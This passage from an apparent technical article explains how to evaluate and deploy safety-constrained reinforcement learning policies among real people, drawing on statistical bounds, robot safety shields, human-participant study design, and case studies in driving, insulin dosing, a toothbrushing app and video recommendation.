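| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 98 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 31 | 9.7% |

Running ten times as many sessions with the same 30 people barely improves the bound. If the correlation between sessions from the same person is 0.3, those 30 people can never provide more information than 100 independent sessions, so money is usually better spent on recruiting more people.

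An evaluator can't estimate the correlation between a person's sessions from a study with no violations, so the estimate has to come from earlier studies or from near-misses. It is safer to treat each person as a single observation. If none of 30 people had a violation in ten sessions each, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of people would have any violations over ten sessions. That bound needs no assumption about correlation, and it also covers the case in which a few people are harmed every time. In the earlier example of a system that harms the same 20 of its 1,000 users in every session, a trial with 30 randomly chosen users would include none of those 20 more than half the time.

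However many people take part, the bound covers only people like the participants and only the policy they used. It does not cover a policy from another training run, even one with the same settings.

### Checking while the data come in

An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. In practice, people look at the results every week and stop when they like what they see. This breaks the guarantee because the sample size then depends on the data, as Stephan Bongers of the Dutch research institute CWI explained in 2026.

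An arm with a true violation rate of 1% per session has only a 5% chance of completing 300 sessions without a violation. But if the team responds to each violation by adjusting a setting that makes no difference and restarting the count, the arm will eventually complete 300 clean sessions in a row, after about 1,940 sessions on average. The team will then report that the rate is below 1%, and if the report leaves out the earlier sessions, the final 300 will look like a fair test.

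A *confidence sequence* repairs this by giving a bound U_n for every sample size, with the guarantee covering all of them at once:

$$\Pr\big(p\le U_n\ \text{for every } n\big)\ge 0.95$$

With an anytime-valid bound, the evaluator can check the results after every session and stop at any time. One simple version rejects a possible violation rate once the likelihood of the data, averaged over all possible rates, is 20 times the likelihood under that rate. After n sessions without a violation, the upper bound U_n solves (n + 1)(1 − U_n)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 sessions that is 2.9%, compared with 1% from the rule of three, and reaching 1% takes 984 clean sessions. Because the anytime-valid bound needs so many more sessions, an evaluator who can commit to a fixed number should do so, but a trial that must be able to stop early to protect people can't.

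Bongers and colleagues extend confidence sequences to off-policy evaluation. In a test on a small grid game, ordinary confidence intervals missed the true value at several sample sizes, while the sequence kept its overall error rate within the limit. Their version is asymptotic, meaning it holds approximately for large samples, so it needs care when violations are rare.

A confidence sequence stays valid no matter when the evaluator chooses to look at the data, but it assumes that the quantity being measured is fixed, which isn't true if the arm keeps learning. Suppose the policy updates after every ten sessions and 300 sessions pass without a violation. The newest version has had at most ten of those sessions, which bounds its own violation rate at only about 26%. The other 290 sessions tested earlier versions. The evaluator can still make a valid statement about the average rate over all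 30 versions, but that average doesn't bound the rate of the next one. The sessions also depend on each other, because earlier workers' behaviour shaped the policy that later workers met. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) surveys the statistics of such data and finds useful tools for this but also notable gaps.

The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy, test it, and let people use only the version that passed. Testing every update also works if the evaluator divides the allowed error among the tests. With 20 updates and a total allowed error of 5%, each test gets 0.25%, and each update needs about 600 violation-free sessions to bound the violation rate at 1%, instead of about 300. Frequent updates soon require more sessions with people than is practical.

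### What driving shows about scale

Driverless cars have more recorded exposure to real people than any other learned system that moves among them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. This figure again follows from the rule of three. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million.

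Since some deaths were likely, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles would be needed if deaths occurred. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and 11 billion would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. Injuries are far more common, so detecting the same improvement in injuries would take 161 million miles. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release.

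Ten years later, the cars have driven those miles, but they did so after release. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study from an institute funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of those miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Because the two estimates agree, the injury result is hard to dismiss. Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

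These figures are evidence about exposure and do not test constrained learning, since nobody compared cars trained under a cost budget with cars trained without one. The total pools many software releases because splitting it would leave too few miles for each, so it averages over policies that Waymo has mostly replaced. The comparison covers only surface streets.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11 and that Waymo paused freeway rides in every city that had them. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over similar incidents and resumed them in July after a recall, according to Engadget's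 *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 cars that entered closed lanes after October 1, including three on November 9, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures.

Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so a cost function that counted only injury crashes would have recorded zero even though cars drove towards road crews. The incidents were also clustered, like sessions with the same worker. Every car on the same software release has the same weakness, so three cars entering one closure are closer to one failure than to three. Total mileage is a poor measure of exposure to this hazard because most miles contain no closure. To show that cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, an evaluator would need to observe the same software at about 300 separate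 closures with no entries.

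## Running a study with human participants

Simulations and old records can rule out bad policies, but only sessions with people can show how they react to a new one. Suppose the factory has two policies for the tool-handing arm, one trained under a cost budget and one trained on reward alone. To test whether the constrained policy attempts fewer unsafe movements around workers who have never used the arm, the factory plans to recruit 60 such workers, assign each at random to one policy, and have them work with the arm for 20 minutes on each of four days. Both policies are frozen and run behind the same safety layer.

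If every worker tried both policies, the study would need fewer people, because each worker would serve as their own comparison. But a worker who had been startled by one policy would probably be more careful with the next, making the second policy look safer than it is. Randomly assigning each worker to only one policy avoids this but requires more workers.

### Ethical review and risk assessment

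An independent ethics committee has to approve the plan before recruitment starts. The application describes what could go wrong, what participants will know in advance, how they can stop the robot arm, and who will see the video. Employees need extra protection because they may feel unable to refuse. Their manager should not learn who declined or how any individual performed, and anyone who leaves early should still get full pay.

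In the risk assessment, the team considers how badly each hazard could injure workers, how often they are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. It should remove hazards where it can, guard against the rest, and rely on instructions last. Robot researchers often replace a hazard with something harmless. For example, when Xie and colleagues taught a robot to pour water, they kept the nozzle sealed until the participant was satisfied with the robot's movements. The factory could blunt its chisels, although workers may then handle them less carefully than sharp ones.

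Researchers should have a good reason for leaving a hazard out of the assessment. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a learned robot deployed in a factory. In its safety analysis, the peak kinetic energy in a worst-case free contact was 0.295 joules, well below the threshold for a hand. The analysis did not cover contact with the head, because the robot worked below 1.2 metres, under average head height. But a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped screw puts their head in that space. According to the same analysis, lowering the robot's slow-down speed from 70% to about 43% of normal would meet the threshold for the head too. The tool-handing study should accept that loss of speed.

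### How the safety layer works

Either policy may attempt something dangerous, so preventing injuries can't be left to the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed a shield that is separate from the learner and blocks an action only if it could endanger safe behaviour. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one for robot arms, called SaRA shield. It works in five steps:

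1. Five times a second, the policy picks a target position for the arm's joints, and the shield plans an *intended path* towards it.
2. Every 4 milliseconds, the shield takes the next short piece of the intended path and adds a *fail-safe path*, which brakes the arm to a complete stop.
3. It calculates the person's *reachable set*, meaning all the space their body could occupy before the arm has stopped, and the space the arm would pass through.
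4. If the two never overlap, the arm carries out the next piece of the intended path.
5. If they could overlap, the arm follows the last fail-safe path that passed the check.

The arm starts at rest and moves only when it has a checked way to stop again. By induction, it can always stop before it reaches the person.

For a hand treated as a single point, the reachable set after time t is a sphere with radius

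$$r(t)=\varepsilon+v_{\max}\,(\tau+t)$$

where ε is the largest measurement error, τ is the sensor delay, and v_max is the fastest the hand is assumed to move. With an error of 1 centimetre, a delay of 0.05 seconds, a top speed of 1.6 metres per second and an arm that needs 0.15 seconds to stop, the radius is 33 centimetres.

A shield that always stops the arm would make handovers impossible. Thumm and colleagues therefore gave Human-Robot Gym a second mode, which allows contact but first slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second. The arm keeps moving at full speed whenever the check rules out contact. If the slowing starts 5 centimetres from the worker's hand, the arm takes ten seconds to reach it, and an impatient worker may well reach in and grab the tool.

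A newer version of the shield allows faster contact. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) use the reachable sets to check whether the arm could trap a body part or would only bump into it. They cite experiments in which people could safely withstand up to 20 times as much force when they were free to move away. The shield then keeps the arm's kinetic energy below the injury threshold for that type of contact and that part of the body.

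### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if several facts about the person, the sensors and the robot are true.

- *Human speed.* The 2022 version assumes that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from a machine-safety standard. The 2024 paper gives 1.6 as an example. If a startled worker's hand moved at 3 metres per second, it could cover 61 centimetres in the example above, and the shield would have checked only 33.
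- *Sensing.* The shield needs the position of every relevant body part, within a known error and delay. Thumm and Althoff suggest a motion-capture system. A camera that loses sight of a hand behind a toolbox breaks this assumption.
- *The robot model.* The 2022 version assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, though extensions can allow for deviations. The model also has to include whatever the arm is holding. A screwdriver that sticks out 15 centimetres beyond the modelled shape could reach the worker first.
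- *Injury thresholds.* A shield that permits contact is only as good as its data on what hurts. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues argue that simple rules in the robot standard are not enough. Its reduced-speed limit of 0.25 metres per second can still produce excessive force if the robot is heavy, and a laboratory study found its limits for sharp or edged contacts too high to prevent skin damage.

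Even when every assumption holds, the stopping mode guarantees only that the arm is stationary when contact occurs. In one of Thumm and Althoff's simulated tests, about 10% of episodes ended with the person walking into the stopped robot.

### Can a proof replace realistic people?

A shield arguably makes realistic models of people unnecessary for safety. The reachable set includes every human movement below the speed limit, so a worker who trips gets the same protection as one who stands still, and nobody has to predict which will happen. This is an advantage over testing with simulated people.

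The argument works for impacts as long as the assumptions hold. That depends partly on how people behave, so the team has to measure how fast a startled hand moves and how often a worker blocks the camera.

The proof does not cover some other harms. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, point out that a robot can stay within every physical limit and still startle someone into a rapid involuntary movement. A worker who jerks backwards may hit a shelf, or cut themselves on the chisel they are holding. The proof also does not cover exhaustion, fear or misplaced trust that builds slowly. If the shield is sound, the study can spend less effort on estimating how often the arm would strike someone at speed and more on these harms.

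### What the safety layer hides

A shield that protects participants also changes what the study measures. In Thumm and Althoff's test with random goals, the robot without a shield had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, and the robot with a shield had none. Both reached their goals about 65% of the time. The absence of dangerous collisions is a result for the policy and shield together, since Thumm and Althoff did not report how the shielded policy would behave without the shield. Training may have done little to make that policy cautious, because its reward contained no penalty for endangering the person and being stopped only delayed the robot.

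In the tool-handing study, both policies might finish with a perfect record for completely different reasons:

| Per 1,000 handovers (invented figures) | Constrained policy | Unconstrained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts above the force limit | 0 | 0 |
| Times the layer slowed or stopped the arm | 40 | 350 |
| Of those, contacts above the limit that were likely without the layer | 2 | 60 |

The log therefore has to record every intervention, including the action the policy proposed, the action the arm carried out, and the positions and speeds of the arm and the worker. To fill in the last row, the team replays each intervention in a simulator, lets the arm continue along its intended path, and checks whether it would have hit the worker's hand as the hand moved in the recording. This works for only a fraction of a second, because after that the worker's recorded movement is partly a reaction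 to the arm stopping, and nobody knows how the worker would have moved if it had kept going.

The middle row is a poor measure by itself. The layer is designed for the worst case of where the worker might move, so many of its stops prevent nothing. A worker who lunges can also trigger it when the policy has made no error. Random assignment should spread such workers fairly evenly between the two policies.

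Researchers should log every correction to the policy's actions, including those gentler than an emergency stop. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes ways to reduce the number of fail-safe interventions by replacing risky actions early or shifting them to nearby safe ones. This should make movement smoother, but the policy still proposed a risky action each time.

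### Choosing a setting

More realistic settings usually carry more risk and give the researchers less control. The main options are:

| Setting | Best used for | What is missing | Physical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes (short written scenarios) | Comparing many robot responses cheaply | Movement, time pressure, habit | None |
| Online game | Seeing how people and a policy adapt to each other | Bodies and fear of injury | None |
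| Virtual reality | Close approaches, surprise, deliberate misuse | Touch, and the weight of a real arm | Nausea, tripping |
| Hidden human operator | Reactions to behaviour the policy can't yet produce safely | The learned policy itself | Depends on the robot |
| Laboratory robot | Forces, distances and startle reactions | Noise, deadlines and routine | Low if the layer works |
| Workplace | Shortcuts, fatigue and long-term habits | Control over conditions | Highest |

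In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden operator controls the robot while participants believe it is acting by itself. The operator could make the arm pause halfway through a handover to see who reaches in. This shows how people respond to a pause, but not how often the learned policy would pause. Virtual reality also has practical limits, and *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) lists awkward headsets, motion sickness and fatigue.

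For the tool-handing arm, a sensible order is a small virtual-reality pilot, then the main study with a real arm in a laboratory bay, then a trial on the shop floor. Each stage should begin only after the previous one has finished without unexplained contacts. Xie and colleagues similarly ran two simulation games before using a real arm.

### Surprise, distraction and misuse

People who sit still and watch the robot are easy to protect but reveal little about accidents. Kirschner and colleagues found a careful way to study distracted people. Each of their 29 participants sat in front of a robot arm and answered a quiz on a tablet. The arm traced squares 44 centimetres away, then suddenly approached and stopped between 0 and 25 centimetres from the tablet. It approached at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in another.

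The researchers told participants that the robot would move but not when it would approach, so that they could surprise them without lying. Two people separately checked the videos for signs of being startled, such as rapid blinking, jerking shoulders or a frozen body. The main coder did not know the purpose of the study during the first round, and coded the videos again two months later to check consistency. The researchers used these data to build a speed limiter that slows the arm when it is close enough to startle someone. In a trial with 11 people, it prevented involuntary movements in five out of six cases.

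Only the first of the six approaches was a complete surprise, because participants knew what to expect from the rest. The tool-handing study could therefore include one unexpected approach at a random point in each session, always at a speed that would be harmless if the worker's hand shot forward. To distract workers, the study could have them sort parts or answer a supervisor's questions while they wait for tools.

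Testing misuse requires more separation between person and machine, so that participants never have to choose between following the researcher's instructions and staying safe. In virtual reality, the team can ask participants to try to make the robot arm fail by grabbing it, blocking it, or offering a hand and pulling it away. The team can then repeat the worst cases on the real arm, using a dummy hand with force sensors.

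Ordinary instructions can distort behaviour too. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, told participants to be cautious around the robot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, told a person to ignore the robot and look at a phone. A real worker would probably do some of both. It is better to give participants the briefing new employees would get, and no further instructions.

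### Novices and repeated sessions

Engineers who built a robot arm make poor test subjects because they know what its pauses mean. Most of Xie and colleagues' 15 participants had no experience operating robot hardware, and some corrected the arm so timidly that it learned little. Human mistakes were the main reason trials failed across their user studies, and the researchers themselves would probably have made fewer mistakes.

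Participants should also be people whose data was not used to train the policy. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues criticise an earlier study of human-robot packing for never testing its policy on anyone outside the training group.

It takes at least four sessions to see how caution changes with practice. Kirschner and colleagues let participants program the robot themselves in small groups, then repeated the surprise test. The factory study should report its first and last sessions separately. Four days is still too short to see how caution changes over a year of night shifts.

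### What published studies did with people

Published tests of robots with people tend to be small, and they measure very different things.

| Study | People | New to robots? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirschner and colleagues, 2021 | 29, then 11 | Not stated | Speed limiter prevented involuntary movement in five of six cases |
| Liu and colleagues, 2022 (TIAGo robot) | Not stated | Not stated | No collisions in 25 trials; minimum distance 18.5 cm |
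| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | 15 | Mostly | 84% of trials succeeded; no contact forces reported |
| Mulkana and colleagues, 2025 | 12 | Not stated | Forces below 10 newtons in all 360 handovers |

Mulkana and colleagues ran the study closest to the planned one. Their robot picked small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm. The force on the palm stayed below 7 newtons in 95% of handovers, against a limit of 50 newtons. But an energy shield capped the gripper's speed at about 0.8 metres per second throughout, so the low forces can't be credited to the policy alone. They tested the two constrained comparison methods only in simulation, and those methods might also have stayed below 10 newtons with the same shield.

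In separate reaching tests, the robot finished within 1 centimetre of its target only half the time, and some participants helped by moving their hands during the handovers to make up for the error. The 360 handovers also came from just 12 people. Even if none of them ever felt a force above 10 newtons, as many as 22% of similar people might still feel one.

The TIAGo test is better described as a demonstration. A two-armed mobile robot carried a cup, filled with sugar instead of water, past a person who was reaching for something on the same table. The robot succeeded in 96% of trials. However, the test had no comparison policy, the person had been told to ignore the robot, and a motion-capture system tracked them precisely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real people would behave differently and probably try to avoid the robot.

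Some "real-world" tests have no reported participants. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) describes a physical experiment in which a robot arm helps a user set a table. The researchers assumed what the user expected, fixed the objects at preset points and used an empty plastic bottle in place of the glass that might spill. The experiment shows that the plan can run on a real arm, but it provides no evidence about users.

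Newer work has begun to measure how safe people feel. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which robots learned from people's feedback. Half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and only one measured perceived safety. The participants in the larger studies were not representative of the intended users.

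They then ran their own virtual reality experiment with 44 people recruited inside their research institute. Participants sorted crates while a humanoid robot fetched and carried, steered by a game engine's standard navigation rather than a learned policy. One group could give a thumbs up or down at any time, while the other had to answer a prompt after every third crate. The prompted group gave more feedback, and 93% of it was positive, compared with 78% in the other group. But the volunteered feedback matched participants' later ratings of perceived safety much better.

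Participants were asked whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance". A safety stop prevented every collision, so the distance was always literally sufficient, even when the robot came uncomfortably close. As a result, neither the collision count nor the participants' answers revealed the problem. In the tool-handing study, workers should have a button they can press at any time, and should be asked afterwards how safe they felt rather than whether the arm kept its distance.

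None of these studies put a constrained policy and an unconstrained one in front of real people and compared the violations.

### Measures and analysis

The team should decide on its main measure before the first session. A good choice is the number of unsafe actions each policy attempts per 100 handovers, with "unsafe" defined by the same cost function for both. These attempts are common enough to compare the policies with 60 participants, whereas injuries should not happen. Other measures would include contact force, startle reactions, perceived safety and completed handovers.

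Neither the workers nor the people coding the videos should know which policy is running. The analysis should calculate one rate per worker and then compare the two groups of 30. It should also report results for the worst-off workers in each group. The plan also needs stopping rules. For instance, any contact above the force limit should halt the study until the team has found the cause.

Excluding participants or losing them partway through can change a study's result. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four participants who had given no feedback, although they might have been content or too busy to respond. Mulkana and colleagues recruited 12 people, but the degrees of freedom in their statistical tests correspond to eight. In the factory study, the workers most frightened by the arm are the most likely to quit. If five of the 30 using the unconstrained policy leave after the first day, the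 other 25 will probably be calmer, and their later sessions will make the policy look better than it is. The report should count those five among the study's results and give their reasons for leaving.

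## Learning during live use by patients and the public

The factory study used frozen policies, lasted four days and had researchers in the room. In live use, people may rely on a policy for months without supervision, and the policy may keep learning from them. Releasing it in stages limits how many people a bad policy can affect, provided that the team decides beforehand what evidence it needs before starting each stage.

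### Four stages of release

Suppose a hospital wants to use a policy that picks daily insulin doses.

| Stage | What the policy does | Evidence needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Calculates doses from live data, but nobody acts on them | Safe results in simulation and on old records |
| Approved advice | Suggests a dose, which a doctor accepts or changes | Few unsafe doses and no unexplained data failures while silent; a good rating from experts who don't know which doses came from the policy |
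| Limited autonomy | Makes small dose changes for low-risk patients | A low upper bound on the rate of unsafe suggestions; a tested fallback |
| Wider release | Treats more patients, including frailer ones | A randomised comparison with usual care, with results for each group |

Running a policy silently is a good way to find missing data and absurd doses, but it can't show what the policy's doses would do, because patients still get the doses their doctor chooses.

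During the advice stage, a high approval rate may mean that the suggestions are good or that busy doctors have stopped checking them. Giving doctors practice cases with some wrong doses would help tell these apart. The hospital should also count the unsafe suggestions that doctors corrected.

If the policy keeps learning, each update should run silently before it affects anyone, unless even its worst possible action would do little harm.

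### An insulin policy tested on 16 patients

Early trial and error is impractical in clinics, according to *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so researchers turn to simulators such as UVA/Padova, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for pre-clinical tests. It includes models of glucose regulation, meal absorption, the glucose sensor and the insulin pump. These models do not predict whether someone will skip lunch after taking a dose.

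RL-DITR, a system for type 2 diabetes published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is an early example of staged testing. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports that the system learned by interacting with a model of patients, with rewards based on blood glucose. The researchers then compared it with doctors treating hospital patients. Its doses differed from the reference doses by 1.18 units on average, and it did better than junior and intermediate-level doctors, both on measures like this and in a blinded review. These results are reasonable evidence for letting a policy give advice, but closeness to a reference dose doesn't show what happens to patients who take the recommended dose.

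The last step was a trial with 16 patients and no comparison group. Their average daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, which met the target set in advance. None had severe low blood sugar, or high blood sugar with ketosis (a build-up of acids in the blood). Some of the improvement may have come from the extra attention that trial patients receive. Because the trial was so small, the true share of similar patients who would have severe low blood sugar could still be as high as 17%. The researchers called for larger and more diverse studies, and the results don't support a stronger conclusion than that.

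### Oralytics

Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth properly. Its policy kept learning while patients used it, and the case is unusually well documented. After a pilot with 10 people, the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Each used the app and an electric toothbrush with sensors for 70 days.

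*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that decided twice a day whether to send a person a prompt before their usual brushing time. The decision depended on the time of day, the person's brushing and the number of prompts they had received over the past week, and whether they had opened the app the day before. Another program randomly picked the prompt's content, such as feedback on earlier brushing or a chance to win a gift. Every Sunday, the algorithm updated one shared model using everyone's data.

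#### The penalty and the limits

Too many prompts can annoy people until they ignore them all. In Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, the reward is therefore Q − C. Q is the number of seconds of brushing, minus any time spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. C applies only when the algorithm sends a prompt:

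$$C=\xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar B>111]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A>0.5]+\xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar A>0.8]$$

B̄ is the person's recent average for Q, and Ā is the recent share of decisions that led to a prompt. Each 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose ξ₁ is 20, and someone who brushes for 115 seconds has recently had prompts 60% of the time. If another prompt would add 10 seconds, the reward for sending it is 125 − 20 = 105, which is less than the 115 for not sending it.

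This is a fixed penalty with no cost budget. The team chose its size by testing which values led to the most good brushing in simulation, so annoyance mattered only if it made people brush less.

A separate rule kept the probability of sending a prompt within limits:

$$\rho(x)=L_{\min}+\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{(1+c\,e^{-bx})^{k}}$$

The estimated benefit of a prompt is x, and b, c and k set the shape of the curve. The algorithm averages ρ over its uncertainty about x. A 2022 plan set the limits at 0.35 and 0.75, or about 49 to 105 prompts per person over 140 decisions. People in the trial received 48 on average, so probably either the final lower limit was below 0.35 or some prompts never reached a phone.

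These limits were mainly meant to keep enough randomness for later statistical analysis. The lower limit also forces the algorithm to keep prompting people who don't benefit, which is tolerable for a phone notification but would be unacceptable for a drug.

#### What the simulated people left out

Changing the algorithm mid-trial would have undermined the trial, so the team had to settle the design beforehand. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a simulation from the brushing records of 32 people over 28 days. They fitted a separate model to each person, because a single model did not reproduce the differences between people. None had received prompts, so experts supplied a range of plausible effects for the prompts. For the learning algorithm itself, a shared model worked better in simulation than one per person,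 since 140 decisions provide little data for learning about an individual.

This was a sensible way to choose between algorithms. But the team assumed that a prompt could never make the next brushing worse, and they kept that assumption when they rebuilt the simulator from the trial's data, so it could not show someone skipping a brushing because a prompt had irritated them. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) describes a version, based on the pilot, that did include delayed negative effects.

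The simulation also modeled how long people brushed, but not when. The trial timed prompts using the brushing times that participants reported at the start. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods in which a person both received a prompt and brushed, the person brushed before the prompt arrived. Running more simulated sessions would not have revealed this problem, because the simulated people never brushed early.

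#### Monitoring and incidents

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts problems by severity. Red problems affect participants or ruin the data, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green ones only need documenting for later analysis. Staff checked every day whether anyone was due to get too many or too few prompts, and the software sent automatic emails about most other failures.

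The team also prepared three fallbacks. Each morning, the system produced a schedule for the rest of a person's 70 days, which their phone could follow if it lost contact. If the system couldn't produce a schedule properly, it sent each prompt with a probability of 0.5. If data were missing or malformed, the algorithm left them out of its updates. The trial needed all three:

| Problem | People affected | Result |
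|---|---|---|
| Learning service crashed, twice | 23, then 24 | Phones followed their stored schedules |
| Algorithm couldn't read its database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts sent at random |
| App data missing or malformed, twice | 1 each time | Data left out of learning |
| Control software didn't wait for all the schedules | Some participants | Blank schedules until the next business day |
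| Data saved incorrectly | 7 | Left out of the main algorithm analysis |
| Phones and study systems out of step | 10 | Messages arrived outside the 70-day period |

According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the team did not know the exact cause of the database failures. One app-data failure began only when more people joined and the algorithm made too many requests for data. A pilot with 10 people could easily miss a fault like that, which is a good reason to widen a release gradually.

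*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, a set of guidelines by Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), reports that the checks never found an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside the limits. This is reassuring about the algorithm but less so about the whole system, because some people got blank schedules and others received messages outside the agreed period.

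The same guidelines cover MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use that 122 people aged 18 to 25 tried for 30 days each. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants without updating the algorithm's list, and one person received the option meant for another. Such an error matters little when the algorithm is choosing prompts, but it could kill someone if the algorithm were choosing insulin doses.

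#### What the trial found

To check whether the algorithm had learned anything real, Trella, Zhang and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with prompts set to have no effect in that situation, and looked at whether the estimates from the actual trial stood out from the simulated ones. The algorithm had learned that prompts helped in the evening when someone had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts did not help in the morning when someone was already brushing well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third pattern looked convincing on a graph but was probably due to chance.

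In simulations based on the trial, the shared model raised average brushing quality only slightly compared with separate models, from 69.4 to 69.7 seconds. At the 25th percentile of participants, there was no clear difference.

None of this shows that Oralytics improved anyone's dental health. The researchers left the main health analysis for separate work, and the trial had no group without the app.

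A follow-up trial does have such a group. Tundra Space's trial listing, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, gives a planned enrollment of 230 people and an end date of September 2027. The main outcome is the change in brushing over 19 weeks, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*.

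Gullapalli and colleagues report that this trial sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 0.5 and uses learning only to choose when to send it. For the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8% of the periods when they brushed. The times they had given themselves would have done so in 48.8%. This is an improvement in timing, which may or may not lead to better brushing.

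### A constrained recommender on live users

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has used constrained learning with far more people. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) describes live experiments with a recommender, followed by a full launch on the platform. The system is designed to increase one user response while keeping others in balance. In an earlier version, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), the main response is watch time and the others are interactions with videos, which on such platforms usually include likes, comments and shares.

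The method first learns to estimate the long-term value of each response separately, because some responses are much rarer than others. It then trains one policy for each secondary response. Finally, it trains the main policy to increase watch time, with a penalty for moving too far from the other policies. The penalty is a soft constraint, so it discourages a fall in interactions but doesn't rule one out.

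According to the 2022 version, an improvement of around 0.1% in estimated value is significant in production. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.1% of watch time is less than four seconds a day. A company that can detect such small effects on engagement could also detect small increases in common harms, if it measured them.

However, the constraint is on engagement rather than harm. It can stop the policy from gaining watch time at the expense of likes, but it doesn't limit how long someone watches late at night. It could even increase harm if upsetting videos attract more comments. Kuaishou's work is good evidence that constrained learning can run in a large product, but not that it makes users safer.

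A harm constraint would need to cap something users would want less of, such as lost sleep or videos they regret watching. Data on these harms is hard to collect, since few people answer surveys and those who do may differ from the rest. A company could survey a random sample of users and follow up with those who don't reply.

### Monitoring and stopping rules

A team running a live trial needs limits on more than the quantity its policy optimises. For the hospital's insulin policy, they might look like this (the numbers are examples, and clinicians would have to set the real ones):

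| What staff see | What happens |
|---|---|
| No glucose reading for six hours | A doctor doses that patient |
| One patient spends over 4% of a week with low blood sugar | That patient returns to usual care |
| Doctors change more than 10% of doses in a week | Learning stops and the policy only gives advice |
| Low blood sugar rises in one group, such as patients with kidney disease | The policy stops dosing that group |
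| One severe low that the dose probably caused | Automatic dosing stops for everyone until a review |

A single event triggers the last rule because waiting for statistical proof would take too long. Suppose the policy doubles the monthly risk of a severe low from 1% to 2%. With 100 patients in each group, the hospital would expect one case a month under usual care and two under the policy, a difference that could easily be chance. A doctor can investigate one bad dose immediately, but staff who compare the totals every day should use bounds that allow for repeated checking, such as confidence sequences.

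Stopping the system is safe only if the fallback that replaces it is safe. Sending a random half of the toothbrushing prompts does little harm, but it would be reckless to choose insulin doses at random. A stored insulin schedule is also dangerous if the patient has stopped eating since the system produced it. The hospital should therefore test the switch to a doctor before the trial starts, including at night and with the network down.

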